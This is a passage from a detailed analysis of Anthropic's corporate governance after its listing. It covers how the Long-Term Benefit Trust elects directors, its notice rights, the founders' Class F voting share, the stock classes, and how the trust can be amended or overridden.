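The process is most likely to stop at the fourth step. The trustees can replace three directors with people who share their view and still lose four to three or tie three to three. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, sees this as a limit on how far the trust can hold the company to its mission. He told the Associated Press that the trust cannot determine the directors' everyday decisions, that trustees who disagree must go to the effort of removing directors, and that "they may not be able to remove a majority".

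With the seventh seat empty, attendance could decide the outcome. Directors usually stay out of votes on their own jobs. If Dario Amodei left the meeting, five directors would remain, and the trust's three would be a majority. If he stayed and abstained, six would be present and three votes would not be enough. The directors whom stockholders elect could also block the vote by staying away, because the trust's three directors would be one short of the four needed for a valid meeting. With a fourth director on their side, the trust's directors could meet and act alone. The bylaws may change these defaults, and a court might object to directors who skipped meetings simply to block a vote, but the trustees could hardly count on winning with only three directors.

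A dismissed chief executive would not necessarily leave the board. Dario Amodei is a director as well as an officer, and if he holds a seat elected by stockholders, as seems likely, the trust cannot remove him from it. The founders could use their majority of the general vote to keep him there. His successor would then report to a board that included him and his sister, its chairperson, and would need the continued support of all four Class T directors. Before accepting the job, a candidate would probably ask how secure the seventh seat was.

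The trustees can still guarantee that three directors share their concerns, have access to board papers and can argue their case in board meetings. If the seventh director is independent-minded, the trustees would need to persuade only that one person to win a majority. But under the rules that the Associated Press described, they cannot dismiss a chief executive whom the founders and the seventh director both support.

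### Why require joint consent?

There is a reasonable case for the consent rule. The trustees have no money in the company, they choose their own successors, and there may be only four or five of them. Frazier called relying on such a small group "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". If three of them could replace four directors in a week and have the new board dismiss the management, one bad judgement could do enormous damage, including to safety. Gillian Hadfield, the law professor who spoke with Anthropic during the design, told TheWrap in 2023 that she could see something like the OpenAI crisis happening there too. The published rules would not have prevented it under the old plan, in which the trust would elect three of five directors. Requiring the committee's consent for a seventh director makes it much harder for the trustees to take over the board suddenly.

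The arrangement also resembles a common one in start-ups. Founders elect some directors, investors elect others, and the two groups agree on an independent director who holds the balance. Neither side can then run the company alone, and each has to persuade the director they chose together. The rule on removal makes Anthropic's seventh director especially secure, because the trust cannot dismiss that person without the committee and the founders cannot vote on Class T seats. A director whom neither side can easily dismiss may judge a dispute more fairly than anyone else on the board.

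In ordinary times the consent rule hardly limits the trust, because both sides would probably accept the same sort of respected outsider. But the trust was built for the rare case in which its trustees and the company's leaders disagree about something very serious. The committee could then refuse a nominee precisely because that person might vote against management, and its members would have a say in who casts the deciding vote on their own conduct. Investors may find this reassuring, but it gives the trust much less power than Anthropic described in 2023, when the plan was for the trust to elect a majority of the board.

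Limiting the committee's veto would keep most of its benefit. The committee could have, say, sixty days to object to a nominee and could refuse no more than two in a row, after which the trust's next choice would take the seat. The founders could still keep out someone plainly unsuitable, but they could not use a dispute to keep the seat empty. If the charter already sets such limits, the founders' power over the seventh seat is a modest check on the trust. If it does not, the trust's majority depends on the founders' cooperation whenever that seat falls vacant.

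## What must the trust be told, and can it stop a decision?

Replacing directors takes time, so the trust's influence over a particular decision depends on how early the trustees hear about it. Anthropic partly addressed this in its 2023 design for the Class T stock, which gave the trust the right to advance notice of certain plans as well as the right to elect directors. Anthropic described these plans as actions "that could significantly alter the corporation or its business", and Morley and colleagues called them "key actions", but neither listed them.

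### Notice under the charter

Outsiders know about the list mostly from people who have read copies of the charter. These readers have described two kinds of action, both under charters that predate the listing.

Under its 2024 charter, Anthropic had to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before the sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the total voting power, according to Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The rule took effect in July 2024, when the trust also gained the right to a second board seat. As of October 2026, the charter also covered the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model, according to loops.

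The full list is probably longer, since loops gave these two only as examples. It is also unclear how capable a model must be before the rule applies, and whether the five-day period covers models as well as shares.

The rule on models makes sense because nobody can reliably take back a model once someone else has a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A new owner could strip out the safeguards or copy the weights again. Selling access to Claude over the internet presumably does not count as a transfer, since the weights stay under Anthropic's control. Other cases are less clear, such as installing a model on a government's classified computers. The usefulness of a notice rule depends on how it defines "transfer", and Anthropic has not publicised its definition.

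Both known rules concern a change in who holds the company or the model. They don't cover training a more dangerous model, releasing it to customers, or using it inside the company, which are the decisions people usually say the trust exists for. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems help build better ones. The most dangerous step in that plan might not involve transferring the company or the model.

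### What the listing changed

Anthropic had to amend its charter to create the founders' Class F share, and it is unclear whether the notice rules survived. According to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, the Class T stock has no voting rights on general stockholder matters apart from its power over the Class T directors. This doesn't settle the question, because a right to notice is not a vote. The rules may well have survived in some form, because having to notify the trustees burdens investors very little.

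If the 50% threshold did carry over, transferring the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote, would cross it, but buying every Class A share would not, because Financial Express puts their combined vote at 49.9%. The old rule might also have applied to the creation of the Class F share, if issuing a share counts as selling or transferring it. In that case, the trustees would have had little need for the five days, since Anthropic published its plan more than three weeks before the listing.

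Stein-Perlman wrote in 2024 that he would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he said he did not know what it would cost the company. US securities law now gives the trustees something fairly close, because an investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares and may want to influence it must generally disclose this within five business days. The trustees would learn of the purchase only after it happened, but much earlier than under a 50% rule.

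### Information and advice

The company must notify the trust only of unusual events. Otherwise, the trustees depend mostly on what the company's leaders choose to tell them. When Cuéllar joined in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that the trust advises the board and leadership on how to maximise the benefits of advanced AI and reduce its risks. Nine months later, CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* described the trust as advising on "major decisions involving AI risks and societal impacts". Neither description commits the leaders to ask for advice before a decision, or to explain why if they reject it.

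As a stockholder, the trust can also inspect certain company records for a proper purpose under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. It probably has such a purpose, even without money at stake, because it needs to know how its directors are performing. Delaware narrowed the right in 2025, mainly to formal documents such as board minutes and the papers that directors receive. If the company refuses or stays silent for five business days, the trust can go to court. This process is too slow for an emergency, but it could help trustees who suspect that somebody misled the board months earlier.

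Directors can see much more, because a Delaware director may examine any company records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. Delaware courts have sometimes let directors share confidential information with the stockholder who put them on the board, particularly when everyone understood them to be that stockholder's representatives. Class T directors don't quite fit that description, because the company presents them as independent directors with duties to the whole corporation. An agreement on what they may tell the trustees would settle the question, and Anthropic may already have one.

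The trust seems to have chosen both members of the board's safety and risk committee, which is probably the best source of information the trustees could have. But a committee that gets its information from management can pass on only what management reports.

Anthropic does not seem to have promised the trust a staff, a budget or a right to hire outside experts. These gaps matter more because the trust has no AI safety specialist. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus commits the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working within the company. If they reported to the trustees as well as to management, the trust would have an independent account of the models at almost no extra cost.

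### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding what safeguards they need. Anthropic has rewritten it several times since 2023. The policy gives the trust a part in decisions about training and release, which the known notice rules don't cover.

Under the versions of the policy in force from October 2024 until a major rewrite in February 2026, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of the policy, judged whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability and whether its safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the trust, along with the test report and the feedback on it. The board had to approve any change to the policy and consult the trust about it. No decision needed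 the trust's approval.

The trustees therefore had a right to see the evidence before a risky release, which most stockholders do not have. The policy did not give them a fixed number of days to respond, so management could in principle have sent them the report and released the model the same day.

The 2026 rewrite of the policy removed the commitment to pause development if a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards. Anthropic replaced that commitment with regular risk reports and non-binding safety roadmaps. The trust has probably kept its consultative role, with the new risk reports in place of the old test reports. But its rights under the policy are less secure than its rights under the charter, because a board can change a company policy at an ordinary meeting, while a charter change also needs a stockholder vote and a filing with the state.

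### Does the trust have a veto?

The Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz described a trust with the authority to fill the board and block important decisions. If this meant that the trustees could forbid a particular action, it would be the trust's strongest power, but the evidence is mostly against this reading.

Anthropic's 2023 announcement mentioned only a right to notice. Two weeks before the Journal's article, loops reviewed the charter and again found only rights to notice of company actions, and presumed that the trust would have to stop an action through its directors. NDTV Profit likewise found only the power over directors in the prospectus. Anthropic would almost certainly have had to describe a veto over major decisions prominently there, because it would matter a great deal to investors. The unpublished agreements could contain further powers, but a secret veto in a listed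 company seems unlikely.

The Journal may have been using "block" loosely, for what a board majority can do. Anthropic's wording may also have caused confusion. It called the trust's notice rights "protective provisions", which in venture capital usually means a list of actions that a company may not take without its investors' consent. A reader who knew the usual meaning could easily assume that the trust had a veto.

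Before the listing, the trust could veto one thing, the conversion of Class T stock into ordinary shares, according to loops. This veto protected the trust's own position, subject to any stockholder override, but gave it no control over what the company did.

Anthropic's investors once had something closer to a real veto. Under earlier versions of the charter, certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement needed the approval of either the director elected by the preferred stockholders or at least 61% of the directors. Three directors on a board of five are only 60%, so the three whom the trust could eventually elect would have needed a fourth vote to overrule the investors' director. Loops found that the charter no longer contained this rule by October 2026, though a separate agreement with investors probably still gave that director some powers.

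There is a reasonable argument against giving the trust a veto. Fortune (2026) described a paper in which the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter warn that the guardians of a company's mission may harm its investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended. If a trust blocked a release, for instance, a less careful developer might take the market. Anthropic seems to have wanted its board to carry this responsibility, writing in 2023 that it expected the board to "make the decisions of consequence on the path to transformative AI".

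This argument is much weaker for irreversible actions. If the trustees wrongly block the transfer of a model, the company can make the transfer later, but if they wrongly allow it, the company can't take the weights back. A power to delay such a transfer for, say, sixty days would protect the public without letting the trustees run the business, and would cost investors little.

### What the trustees could do in five days

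Without a veto, the trustees have to use the notice period to get votes on the board. If the five-day rule still applies and Anthropic tells the trust on a Friday evening that it plans to transfer control of the company the following Wednesday, the trustees have three working days. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Step | Likely time |
|---|---|
| The trustees meet and agree on a view | A few hours to a day |
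| They put their case to the Class T directors | A day |
| The directors call and hold a board meeting | One or two days, depending on the bylaws |
| The trust removes a director who disagrees | Minutes, if it can act in writing |
| The trust finds a willing replacement | Weeks or months |
| The replacement studies the plan | Several days |

If the Class T directors already share the trustees' concern, five days is enough for them to meet, vote against the plan or postpone it, and ask for more information. Much of the value of notice is that it lets the trustees raise their concerns with directors who know the trustees can end their time on the board.

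If the directors disagree, five days is too short. Delaware law normally lets a stockholder that holds all of a class act by signing a document, so the trust could probably remove a director within minutes. But removing a director without replacing them weakens the trust's position, since it loses a seat while the other side keeps all of its own. The trust has taken months to fill seats before. The trustees could avoid this delay by keeping a short list of people who have already agreed to serve. Even then, the nominating committee would have a say over one of the four Class T seats.

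While the seventh board seat is empty, the trust has one crude way to block a decision. If the trustees removed the three directors whom they elect outright, only three would remain, one too few for a valid meeting, so the board could not approve anything. The stockholders' directors could not normally fill the empty seats, because those seats belong to the Class T stock. The trustees could stop a merger this way within an hour, without having to find replacement directors. But this would leave a company worth more than a trillion dollars without a working board, and a court might well intervene. The trustees could sensibly use the power only as a threat, and a court or the bylaws might prevent even that.

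None of these methods would stop an action that management can take alone. A merger needs the board's approval, and a model transfer large enough to need notice would probably go to the board too, but a model release might not.

### The trustees at work

The trustees' regular contact with the company probably matters more than formal notice. The Financial Times reported that they meet weekly and hold regular sessions with Anthropic's leaders. A plan for a new model takes months to develop, so trustees who attend these sessions should hear about it long before any notice period begins, and can raise concerns while the plan is still easy to change. Weekly meetings are a serious commitment for people with other jobs, but they don't replace having someone work on the trust's business full time.

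The best example of the trustees' influence is the release of Claude Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It gave access only to selected organisations, so they could repair their systems before similar tools spread. According to the Financial Times, the trustees had encouraged a limited release.

This is evidence that the trustees discuss particular releases with management, which goes further than the long-range role Anthropic described in 2023, and that they favoured caution when it meant losing sales. But it does not show how much they influenced the decision. Management already had strong reasons to hold the model back, including the risk to the company's reputation if criminals used it. The trustees also could not have forced the decision through the board, because Anthropic announced Mythos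 a week before Narasimhan's arrival gave trust-appointed directors a majority. A case in which the trustees talked management out of a wide release it wanted would be much stronger evidence of their influence.

Less is known about Anthropic's rewriting of its scaling policy in February 2026. If the company followed its own rules, the board consulted the trust, which then had only three members, before approving the new version. The trustees do not seem to have said publicly whether they supported dropping the pause commitment. They may have thought it unworkable, since Anthropic would have stopped while its competitors carried on, or they may have objected and been overruled. Outsiders cannot tell which, and this is a serious weakness in a body that is supposed to act for the public. Trustees presumably owe the company confidentiality about its plans, but Anthropic could still publish their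 view of a policy that is itself public.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department came to a head the same week, when the department gave the company about three days to agree to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain. The trust seems to have made no public statement about this either. There is no public account of what advice, if any, it gave, though Richard Fontaine's career in national security would have made him an obvious person to ask.

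The demand involved no change of control and probably no transfer of the kind the charter covers, so Anthropic may not have had to notify the trust. Even if it did have to, the government's deadline would have passed before a five-day notice period ended. The trustees could have influenced Anthropic's answer only if they had already discussed with its leaders which military uses the company should refuse.

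## How is voting power divided among founders, employees, partners and public investors?

The trust fills most of Anthropic's board, but stockholders fill the other three seats and decide on mergers and most changes to the charter. Before the listing, holders of common and preferred stock shared these votes. Since 19 November 2026, one special share has given the seven co-founders a fixed majority of the votes, although they own only about an eighth of the company. Employees, Amazon and all other stockholders own the rest.

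### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of common stock. Classes A and N carry a claim on the company's value, while classes E, F and T carry only votes. The table shows the rules that have applied since the listing.

| Class | Holder | Economic rights | Votes | Transfer and conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff, earlier investors | Full | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Trades on Nasdaq; does not convert |
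| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters | Anthropic issues it only to employees |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote | Anthropic takes it back without payment when the founders' control lapses |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires a vote | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
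| T | The trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes the Class T directors; no general vote | The trustees cannot sell it |

Much of Anthropic's stock is Class N. Amazon owns 14.7% of all the stock and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, so two partners with no general vote hold more than a quarter of it. Neither can get votes by converting its shares, because they convert only when the partner sells them. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund.

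The purpose of the Class E stock is the least clear. Employees who own Class A shares can already vote them, so Anthropic presumably wants employees' votes to count separately on some limited matters. These probably include ending the trust, since Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule it.

### How the founders' share works

Founders of technology companies often keep control through stock with extra votes. In 2025, 15 of the 31 tech companies that went public in the US had more than one class of stock, according to figures from finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. A founder's share typically has several votes (ten, for example) instead of one, and founders lose influence as they sell stock.

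Libnanews explains that, under the charter in force since the listing, the Class F share's number of votes depends, by contrast, on how many other votes there are on the date that determines who may vote. If the Class A holders have V votes, the Class F share has V × 50.1 ÷ 49.9. There seem to be about 7.5 billion Class A shares, so the Class F share currently carries about 7.53 billion votes. If Anthropic sold another billion Class A shares, that would rise to about 8.53 billion, so new stock dilutes everyone's vote except the founders'.

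Each of the seven members of Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the share, regardless of the size of their personal holding, and a simple majority normally decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote. Dario Amodei and his sister would need two more members to do this. Some decisions require more than a simple majority, and ending the trust requires all seven founders to agree. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no say in the Class F vote.

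Seven people voting yes or no always produce a majority, but a deadlock is possible if someone abstains, a member leaves, or an election offers more than two choices. Founder LLC must then generally divide its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders, provided enough of them take part. For example, if one founder has left, the other six split three against three on a merger, and 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, Founder LLC would have to cast 60% of its votes in favour and the merger would pass. The six founders also vote their own Class A shares, but their holdings are nearly equal, so these votes would roughly cancel out and the public would in effect decide. This rule gives public shareholders more say than a tie-break by the chief executive would have, though it may never be used.

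Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes a draft from September 2026 under which founders lose membership if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause". The limit on parting with shares is loose. Lichtenberg reported that the co-founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep their say. Each would then have about 4.8 million shares left, worth roughly $400 million at the offering price of $83. Together, the seven would own about a quarter of one per cent of the company and still control the general vote.

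### What a stake in the company buys

The revised prospectus of November 2026 listed holdings for the seven founders that total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options and about 4.6 million shares that Dario Amodei votes on behalf of charitable funds. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering for about $280 million, leaving the seven with about 1.68 billion.

Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are 14.7% of the company, which implies about 13 billion shares in total and a founders' stake of about 13%. The founders' percentage is lower if all options and other promised stock are counted as shares. On that basis, Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, put the company's value at roughly $1.5 trillion at the offering price, which implies about 18 billion shares and a founders' stake of about 9%.

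The founders' voting power is much larger. Financial Express calculated that each of the seven founders has 3.2% of the Class A stock after the sale, which gives each of them 1.6% of the general vote, or about 11% together. They can vote these shares independently of Founder LLC. When all seven agree, they have Founder LLC's 50.1% plus their own 11% or so, for roughly 61% of the general vote.

| Holder after the listing | Share of the company's stock | Share of the general vote |
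|---|---|---|
| Founder LLC, through the Class F share | 0% | 50.1% |
| The seven founders' own Class A shares | about 13% | about 11% |
| Amazon | 14.7% | 0% |
| Google | 13.7% | 0% |
| A fund with 10% of the Class A shares | about 6% | 4.99% |
| The trust | 0% | 0% |

The fifth row shows a hypothetical fund that bought about 750 million shares, which would cost around $62 billion at the offering price. Its vote would be 10% of 49.9%, or 4.99%. Even if every other outside holder of Class A stock voted with the fund, they would lose by about 39% to 61%. If three founders also joined them, four founders would still win with more than 56%.

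A fund with 10% of the whole company, all in Class A shares, would do a little better. It would own about 17% of that class and have nearly 9% of the general vote. The same money in Class N stock would buy no vote. A tenth of the Class A stock counts as a tenth of the vote only when the founders deadlock, because Founder LLC then has to copy the Class A result. None of these holdings carries a vote on the Class T directors.

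### When the founders' control ends

The Class F share has no expiry date. It starts to lapse only when fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, so at least five of the seven must leave first. Anthropic then buys the share back for nothing after a further 450 days. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement. Dario Amodei is 43, and the founders have stayed together since 2021, so the arrangement could easily last for decades.

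Reports differ on the exact terms. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, a critical column about the October filing, gave the transition as about three years. Libnanews draws on the final prospectus and gives the exact number of days, so its figure is probably right. In the September draft, according to Reuters, the count covered the co-founders "or their successors", which suggests a departing founder might be able to pass on their place. If that wording was kept, the founders' control could continue after all seven are gone.

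The two waiting periods add up to about eighteen months. If the share keeps its full weight during that time, the two remaining founders could jointly cast half of the general vote, and a sole remaining founder could do so alone.

After the lapse, the Class A holders would decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, and the 10% holder would have 10% of the vote. The directors would also begin staggered three-year terms, presumably with two, two and three of them up for election in successive years. Reuters noted in its October report on the public filing that companies once adopted staggered terms to discourage hostile takeovers, and that large US companies have mostly moved to electing every director annually.

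Suppose a hostile buyer then acquired most of the Class A stock. If one of the three seats that stockholders elect came up for election each year, the buyer would need three annual meetings to fill them all, and would still be one seat short of a majority. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trust would be the largest single influence on the board, since the remaining votes would probably be scattered among thousands of investors.

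### How the founders' share got into the filings

Anthropic added the founders' share late. US companies can send draft prospectuses to the securities regulator confidentially before publishing one, and Anthropic had sent its first by June 2026. It later released the drafts, seven in all by 26 October, and a deal lawyer compared them in Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The first draft had no founder share, the trust was to elect a majority of the board, and nobody had a fixed majority of the general vote.

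A later draft added Class F. On 17 September Anthropic also combined the trust's Class T stock into a single share, at a rate of one for a thousand, without changing the trust's powers. Reuters reported the plan for Founder LLC on 28 September. The draft Reuters had seen put both Amodeis, and a third director whom Anthropic had not yet named, in the seats that Class F and Class A holders elect.

The change took power mainly from future public investors. Under the first draft, the founders' own shares would have given them about 22% of the general vote, assuming the partners' stock had no votes then either. That would have been a strong position, but they could still have been outvoted. The trust's right to elect directors looks much the same on the cover of the public filing. The trustees do not seem to have said publicly whether they supported the new share, though it could affect them considerably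 in a dispute.

The timing of the arrangement protected the founders in court. The lawyer in Legal 500 contrasts Anthropic with Cloudflare, an internet company whose founders face a lawsuit in Delaware because they tried to add such control seven years after listing. Anthropic disclosed the arrangement on the front page before public investors bought their shares, so those investors have little basis for complaining that they lost voting power.

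### A controlled company and its committees

Controlled-company status exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's rule on nominations. It also lets the company operate without a majority of independent directors and allows executives to help set pay. Anthropic still needs an independent audit committee to oversee its accounts.

Anthropic would probably have qualified as a controlled company without the founders' Class F share. That share carries a majority of the vote for only three of the seven board seats, and the prospectus bases controlled-company status on the trust's power to elect most of the board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The trust already had that power. The lawyer in Legal 500 thought Anthropic issued the share just before the offering so that it would be a controlled company from the start of trading, but that explanation seems incomplete.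 Anthropic should also remain a controlled company after the founders' share lapses, as long as the trust keeps its seats.

Anthropic has used little of this freedom so far. Financial Express reported that most of the company's directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and compensation committees. The nominating and corporate governance committee is the exception because Daniela Amodei has a seat on it.

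The presence of Anthropic's president on the committee changes little for the three seats that stockholders elect, because the founders can choose the winners anyway. It matters more for the seventh director, whose appointment needs the committee's consent. An independent committee might have been fairly neutral between the trust and the founders. Anthropic could defend her seat by arguing that she knows better than any outsider what the board lacks, but she could advise the committee without being a voting member. The company could also put executives on its compensation committee later, and public investors would have no vote to stop it.

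### Pressure from investors who cannot win a vote

The Los Angeles Times column asked what shareholders could do if Anthropic's management failed, and answered "Nothing." Anthropic similarly warns buyers of Class A stock that they generally cannot change the outcome of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote". These stockholders cannot replace the management, but the column's answer is slightly too strong, because they can sue, and Delaware law gives a class of stock its own vote on some changes that harm it.

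Investors did not seem to mind the weak votes. Demand was nearly seven times the number of shares on offer, and the stock rose about 38% on its first day. Ritter found that tech companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that weak votes help investors, since founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can demand such terms.

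Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, argues that public investors can influence Anthropic without winning votes. He told NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that if decisions made for safety hurt profits, "the stock price will react", and investors will have reasons to apply pressure. Anthropic's 5,300 employees also have a direct stake in the share price. NPR put their combined holdings at about $232 billion, which would average some $44 million each if the figure leaves out the founders. If delaying a model cut the share price by a fifth, employees would lose about $46 billion on paper.

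Before the listing, employees already owned stock and investors already had an interest in the company's growth. But a private company's share price changes mainly when it raises money, perhaps a few times a year, whereas Anthropic's price now moves every trading day. The selling rules add to the pressure. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. Most holders face limits on selling for 180 days, with some early releases, and the founders may sell a portion after the first-quarter results. A safety decision in spring 2027 could therefore come just as many of the people making it are preparing to sell.

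The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity weakens their personal motive but doesn't remove it. A founder with $20 billion of equity would keep $4 billion, and would probably also care how much money their chosen charities receive.

Investors who cannot vote can also influence Anthropic by declining to invest if it needs to raise money again to meet its spending commitments. By the end of September 2026, it had committed to spend about $900.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within twelve months, according to Asianet Newsable. Its revenue in the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion.

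That danger doesn't look immediate. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing and raised about $105 billion for itself, before fees, in the offering and accompanying private sale. At the opening bell, Dario Amodei said the listing strengthened the company's finances and its resolve, and promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. He is probably right about the next year or two, but his promise isn't binding. It would face a hard test if a rival were ahead and the large payments were falling due. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped delay the Mythos model for several months, but "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack".

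### A second guard or a rival to the trust?

Anthropic presents the founders' share as protection for its mission, writing in the prospectus that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also acknowledged that their control could make it harder to complete unwanted mergers or tender offers (bids made directly to stockholders) or to remove directors. On this view, the trust keeps investors from choosing most of the board, and the founders keep them from using the general vote to sell the company or rewrite its charter. The founders' record gives this view some support. Before the listing, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, resisted the Pentagon's demands, and chose not to develop image and video generators, although the last choice also saved computing power for other work.

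The other reading is that the founders gained a check on the only body able to replace their allies on the board. Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely. In a dispute between trustees and management, the founders would have three directors of their own, a voice in choosing the seventh, and a way to end the trust if employees and other stockholders supported them. According to the Los Angeles Times column, it is unclear what would happen if the trustees came to believe that the founders were no longer devoted to safety.

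Having seven founders instead of one provides some internal check. *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an NDTV opinion piece, argues that this check will probably do little, because the seven share a close culture, similar beliefs and fortunes of about $20 billion each. They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. A majority of the seven could stop Dario Amodei from using the Class F share as he wished, which is a stronger check than most founder-led companies have. It is hard to judge from outside whether four of them ever would.

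Meta's history weakens the case for relying on founders as safeguards. Mark Zuckerberg has voting control, so investors could not force him to chase growth, yet the NDTV piece argues that Facebook chased it after its 2012 listing while invoking its mission of connecting people. Investors sometimes asked for more caution. Shareholder activists raised children's safety at annual meetings, and Meta resisted them for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue. At Anthropic, investors would be outvoted whether they wanted more safety testing or faster releases.

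Both readings can be true, depending on the conflict. The trustees and founders would both oppose a hostile bidder, and the Class F share would make them almost unbeatable. If the trustees thought management reckless, the same share would strengthen the people they were trying to restrain. Anthropic could have kept most of the protection with a narrower share that let the founders veto a sale of the company or a charter change but gave them no vote for directors or role in ending the trust. Public investors would then have elected three directors, still fewer than the trust's four.

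## Who can change or abolish the trust?

When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it let a large enough majority of its stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Since the listing, the founders and employees seem to hold most of this power.

### Why the designers wanted an override

Morley and colleagues called the stockholder override "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions. The trustees elect their own successors, so without an override, stockholders could do little about trustees who used their power badly but lawfully. For example, the trustees might decide that Anthropic should give its models away, and replace directors until most of the board agreed. Investors would want some way to stop this, and so might many people who worry about AI safety.

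The 2023 design allowed three ways of making a change that materially affected the trust:

- the trustees and the stockholders could agree on it;
- the trustees and the board could agree on it, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the directors;
- a supermajority of stockholders could impose it on the trustees.

The trustees and the board could agree changes without stockholder approval only for a limited time. This limit was sensible, because once the trustees could choose most of the directors, they could otherwise have rewritten the trust's rules with their own appointees. The trust probably gained the right to choose most of the directors in the second half of 2024, and from then on every material change needed the stockholders' approval.

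The required supermajority also grew with time, so stockholders could undo a failed experiment more easily in its first years than later. The lawyers explained that Anthropic would learn more about how the trust worked over time, and that commitment would matter more as its technology became more powerful.

### The charter, the trust agreement and the trustees

Someone who wanted to weaken the trust could try to change the charter, which gives the Class T share its powers, or the trust agreement, which governs how the trustees use the share and probably how the trust can end. They could also try to replace the trustees, which would change who controls the share without changing either document.

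| Target | What a change could do | Who had to agree before the listing | Who has to agree since the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Take away the share's power to elect directors | The board and a special majority of stockholders, and probably the trust | The board and stockholders, under conditions specific to the Class T share |
| Trust agreement | Replace the trustees, give them new instructions or end the trust | The trustees with the stockholders, or a supermajority of stockholders alone | Apparently all the founders, and the employees |
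| Trustees | Change how the trust uses its powers | The trustees, after consulting the company | Probably the same |

The charter protects the trust only as well as the trust agreement does. Suppose the charter forbids abolishing the Class T stock without the trust's consent, but the trust agreement lets 85% of stockholders rewrite the agreement. Those stockholders could replace all the trustees with new ones who would consent to abolishing the stock, without breaking the charter. Morley and colleagues wrote that the design used one harmonised set of amendment processes for the charter, the trust agreement and the main agreements between the trust and the company.

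Under the 2023 design, one of those agreements let the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company could refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. This gave the trustees a much stronger claim to information than the charter's notice rules did, but the override covered this agreement too. Stockholders who wanted to avoid attention could therefore have left the trust its share but cut off its access to company information.

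Changing the trustees requires no stockholder vote and no filing with Delaware. Anthropic's leaders cannot appoint trustees, but the trustees must consult them. If the leaders regularly persuaded the trustees to choose agreeable successors, the trust would keep all its powers but rarely use them. Agreeable trustees could also have consented to changes in the trust's rules, making the supermajority unnecessary. When the trust had three members in 2026, getting its consent probably meant persuading two of them.

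### The thresholds in the 2024 charter

Anthropic's 2023 announcement did not give the size of the supermajorities. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from the state of Delaware in June 2024 and published the figures on AI Lab Watch. To amend the parts of the charter that protect the trust, stockholders had to reach the "Transfer Approval Threshold", either in one vote of all the voting stock or in separate votes of three groups, each of which had to approve.

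| Route | Until about November 2025 | After that |
|---|---|---|
| One vote of all voting stock | 75% | 85% |
| Separate votes: founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Separate votes: Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| Separate votes: other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |

The stricter figures applied from one year after the Final Phase-In Date, when the trust gained the right to elect a majority of directors. Stein-Perlman put that date in November 2024. The percentages were based on all outstanding shares in each group, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. They excluded the Class T stock and the non-voting preferred stock.

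The charter also required the votes of at least 75% of the board, meaning four of five directors or six of seven, so two directors could block a change. Until Reed Hastings joined in May 2025, however, Jay Kreps was the only director the trust had appointed, and the others could have outvoted him.

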